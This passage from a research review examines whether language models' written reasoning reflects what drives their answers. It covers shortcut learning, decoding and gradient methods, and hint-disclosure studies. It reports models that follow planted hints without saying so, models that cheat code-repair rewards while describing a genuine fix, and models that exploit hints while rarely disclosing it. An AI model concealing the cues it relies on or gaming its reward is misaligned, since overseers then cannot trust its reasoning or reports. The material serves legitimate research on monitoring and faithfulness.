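With α = 1, the value used in the main experiments, the formula favors answers that the reasoning made more likely. Suppose a harmless post contains a username, and the model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.9 from the post alone. After writing that the post implies nothing offensive, the model still gives "offensive" a probability of 0.6. The adjusted scores are 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4 for "offensive" and 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6 for "inoffensive", so "inoffensive" has a probability of 0.8 after normalization.

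Yamaguchi tested this on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by changing the reasoning given to Qwen3-8B.

| Reasoning supplied | Ordinary decoding | Adjusted decoding |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 89.2 | 89.9 |
| Reference solution | 94.9 | 95.8 |
| Reasoning for a different problem | 43.4 | 27.8 |

With no reasoning, the model scored 50.1%. With ordinary decoding, it kept most of that accuracy when given reasoning from another problem, so it must often have answered from the question. The adjustment made it follow the supplied text more closely, which helped in some cases and hurt in others.

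The adjusted method helped only a little in ordinary use. One annotator judged the model's reasoning correct on 1,201 of the 1,319 test problems, but ordinary decoding still gave wrong answers to 33 of these. The adjusted method corrected 10 of the 33 and made none of the correct answers wrong. On the 118 problems with incorrect reasoning, it did not change whether any answer was correct.

Yamaguchi warns that these results show the answer depends more on the reasoning, not that the reasoning is faithful, and that the method can amplify bad reasoning. This matters for spurious cues because the formula discounts whatever the question alone suggests, including legitimate evidence. If a username has already led the model to write that a harmless post is insulting, the adjustment would make the wrong label more likely. The experiments did not include a planted cue or fine-tuning on explanations.

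### What shortcuts in the training data do to the reasoning

Training can also make a model's reasoning worse while its answers stay accurate. In a 2026 study of story questions, Zhong and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning and had language models grade the trained models' reasoning. After training on ExploreToM, the dataset with shortcuts, logical consistency fell from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10, although accuracy was high. The models are very unlikely to have reached their answers by following such incoherent reasoning.

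Two simple rules explain how this could happen. In ExploreToM, naming the only room in the story, or the one it emphasizes, correctly answers 98% of the questions about rooms. Naming the last container mentioned correctly answers 72% of the questions about containers. Together, these rules reach 87% accuracy without using any information about what anyone believes.

The same graders' score for "faithfulness" rose from 3.2 to 9.8. This score measures whether the reasoning stays true to the story and invents no events, not whether it reports how the model reached its answer. Zhong and colleagues call the high score meaningless because a model with a shortcut needs only a few words and doesn't have to invent anything.

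The same training raised the logical consistency of the model's reasoning from 4.2 to 8.3 on OpenToM, another dataset of stories, which has no known shortcuts. When the researchers gave this reasoning, without its final answers, to the original, untrained model, that model's accuracy rose from 46.4% to 74.7%, so the reasoning contained useful information. This doesn't show that the trained model relied on that information. In about 15% of its errors, it chose the wrong option after reasoning correctly.

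Zhong and colleagues also edited the stories so that the correct answer changed, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". Unlike in the cue test, a good model should change its answer here. On OpenToM, the reasoning model's accuracy fell from 89.1% to 81.2%, while that of a model trained only on answers fell from 83.1% to 66.0%. The reasoning model responded better to the edits, but the two models also differed in training method, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

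Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, try to find the training examples responsible for shortcuts. They look for examples that teach the answer without teaching the reasoning, using two measurements of the gradient, the direction in which an example pushes the model's weights:

- *A* is the cosine similarity between the example's gradient and the average gradient on a trusted validation set. A low value means that learning from the example doesn't help on the trusted data.
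- *R* is the share of the gradient's size that comes from the answer tokens rather than the reasoning tokens.

In their experiments, the score for each example is

S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

and the example's weight in training is exp(−3S). An example with A = 0.1 and R = 0.8 has a score of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so its weight falls to about 0.22. The method also edits the gradients of suspicious examples, shrinking the part that comes from the answer and removing the part that lies along the validation gradient. This last step seems odd for an example with A = 0.1, because it discards the only part of the update that agrees with the trusted data.

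Cao and colleagues tested the method on three synthetic tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether two numbers added up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first number was at least 5. On problems where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, average accuracy across the three tasks was 19.4% with ordinary training and 87.9% with the method. Reweighting the examples without editing gradients reached 40.1%, and editing gradients without reweighting reached 40.5%. The best competing method reached 54.6%.

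The score identified shortcut examples only moderately well, with an F1 of 0.64 for the full method. Flagging the examples the model was most confident about did slightly better, at 0.69.

This is weak evidence about deployed language models. The network had 3.2 million parameters, and its training labels followed the shortcut rule in 70% of examples, apparently even where that rule gave the wrong answer. Removing such errors is easier than weakening a cue that always accompanies correct labels. Unlike explanation fine-tuning, the method also needs 500 validation examples that follow the true rule.

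### Whether models disclose the cues they use

Most recent work on disclosure plants the cue in the prompt instead of the training data. Researchers typically record the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", that points to an option the model did not pick. They keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted option and check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

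*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested how often 12 open-weight reasoning models acknowledged a hint when they switched answers after seeing it, using 498 questions and six kinds of hints. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that encouraged consistency (35.5%) or agreement with the user (53.9%). The study extended a 2025 evaluation by Yanda Chen and others, which found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

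Reasoning models often produce long "thinking" text and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of cases, the thinking text mentioned the hint but the answer text didn't. Both mentioned it in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. The short explanations in the fine-tuning experiments resemble the answer text more than the thinking text, so they may often leave out a cue that influenced the label.

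These rates depend on what counts as disclosure. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) counts reasoning only if it gives the cue as the reason for the answer, not if it merely mentions the cue. This stricter rule makes sense because, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out, a model may mention a hint only to compare it with an answer it has already reached. It also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Young reports that three automated ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

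A hint also differs from a cue learned in fine-tuning. The model can read "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" and repeat it, but an association between usernames and offensiveness is stored in its weights, and the model may be unable to describe it. The evidence on cues learned in training is less encouraging than the hint results. According to Young, Chen's group found that models taught by reinforcement learning to exploit hints disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

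Jia and colleagues tried to improve disclosure during training. In one task, they used reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess as a planted cue. The guess was right 75% of the time, and the reward depended only on the answer. In a second task, models had to repair faulty code, but could cheat by returning a table of the expected outputs while describing a genuine repair in their reasoning. In a third, models trained on math problems without hints and saw wrong hints only in testing.

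Their methods leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. One blocks the answer tokens from reading the prompt directly while the training program calculates the update, so the answer has to draw on the reasoning. The other lets the model read the prompt directly but stops the update from strengthening that connection. Both methods target the direct connection between prompt and answer because it lets an explanation-first model write one thing and answer another.

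The changes made shortcuts and cheating more visible in the written reasoning, but they reduced the influence of wrong hints only in some settings. A model that writes "the professor guessed 42, so the answer is 42" is easier to monitor but no less dependent on the guess, so it will answer incorrectly whenever the guess is wrong.

The study also found that disclosure and dependence on the reasoning don't always go together. On difficult science questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so 54.3% of the time. But when the researchers blocked the models from reading their own reasoning, the DeepSeek model's answers shifted more. Jia and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the blocking measure and prefer gradient-based measures, which ranked the models in the expected order. The result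 might also mean that a model can depend heavily on its reasoning while leaving out why the reasoning took the course it did.

No published study seems to have run either of the two basic tests on a model fine-tuned to explain its labels on data with a planted cue. The cue test would need no new training data. Researchers could add or remove usernames in the 500 test posts that Ludan and colleagues used, count the labels that flip, and read the explanations for those posts.
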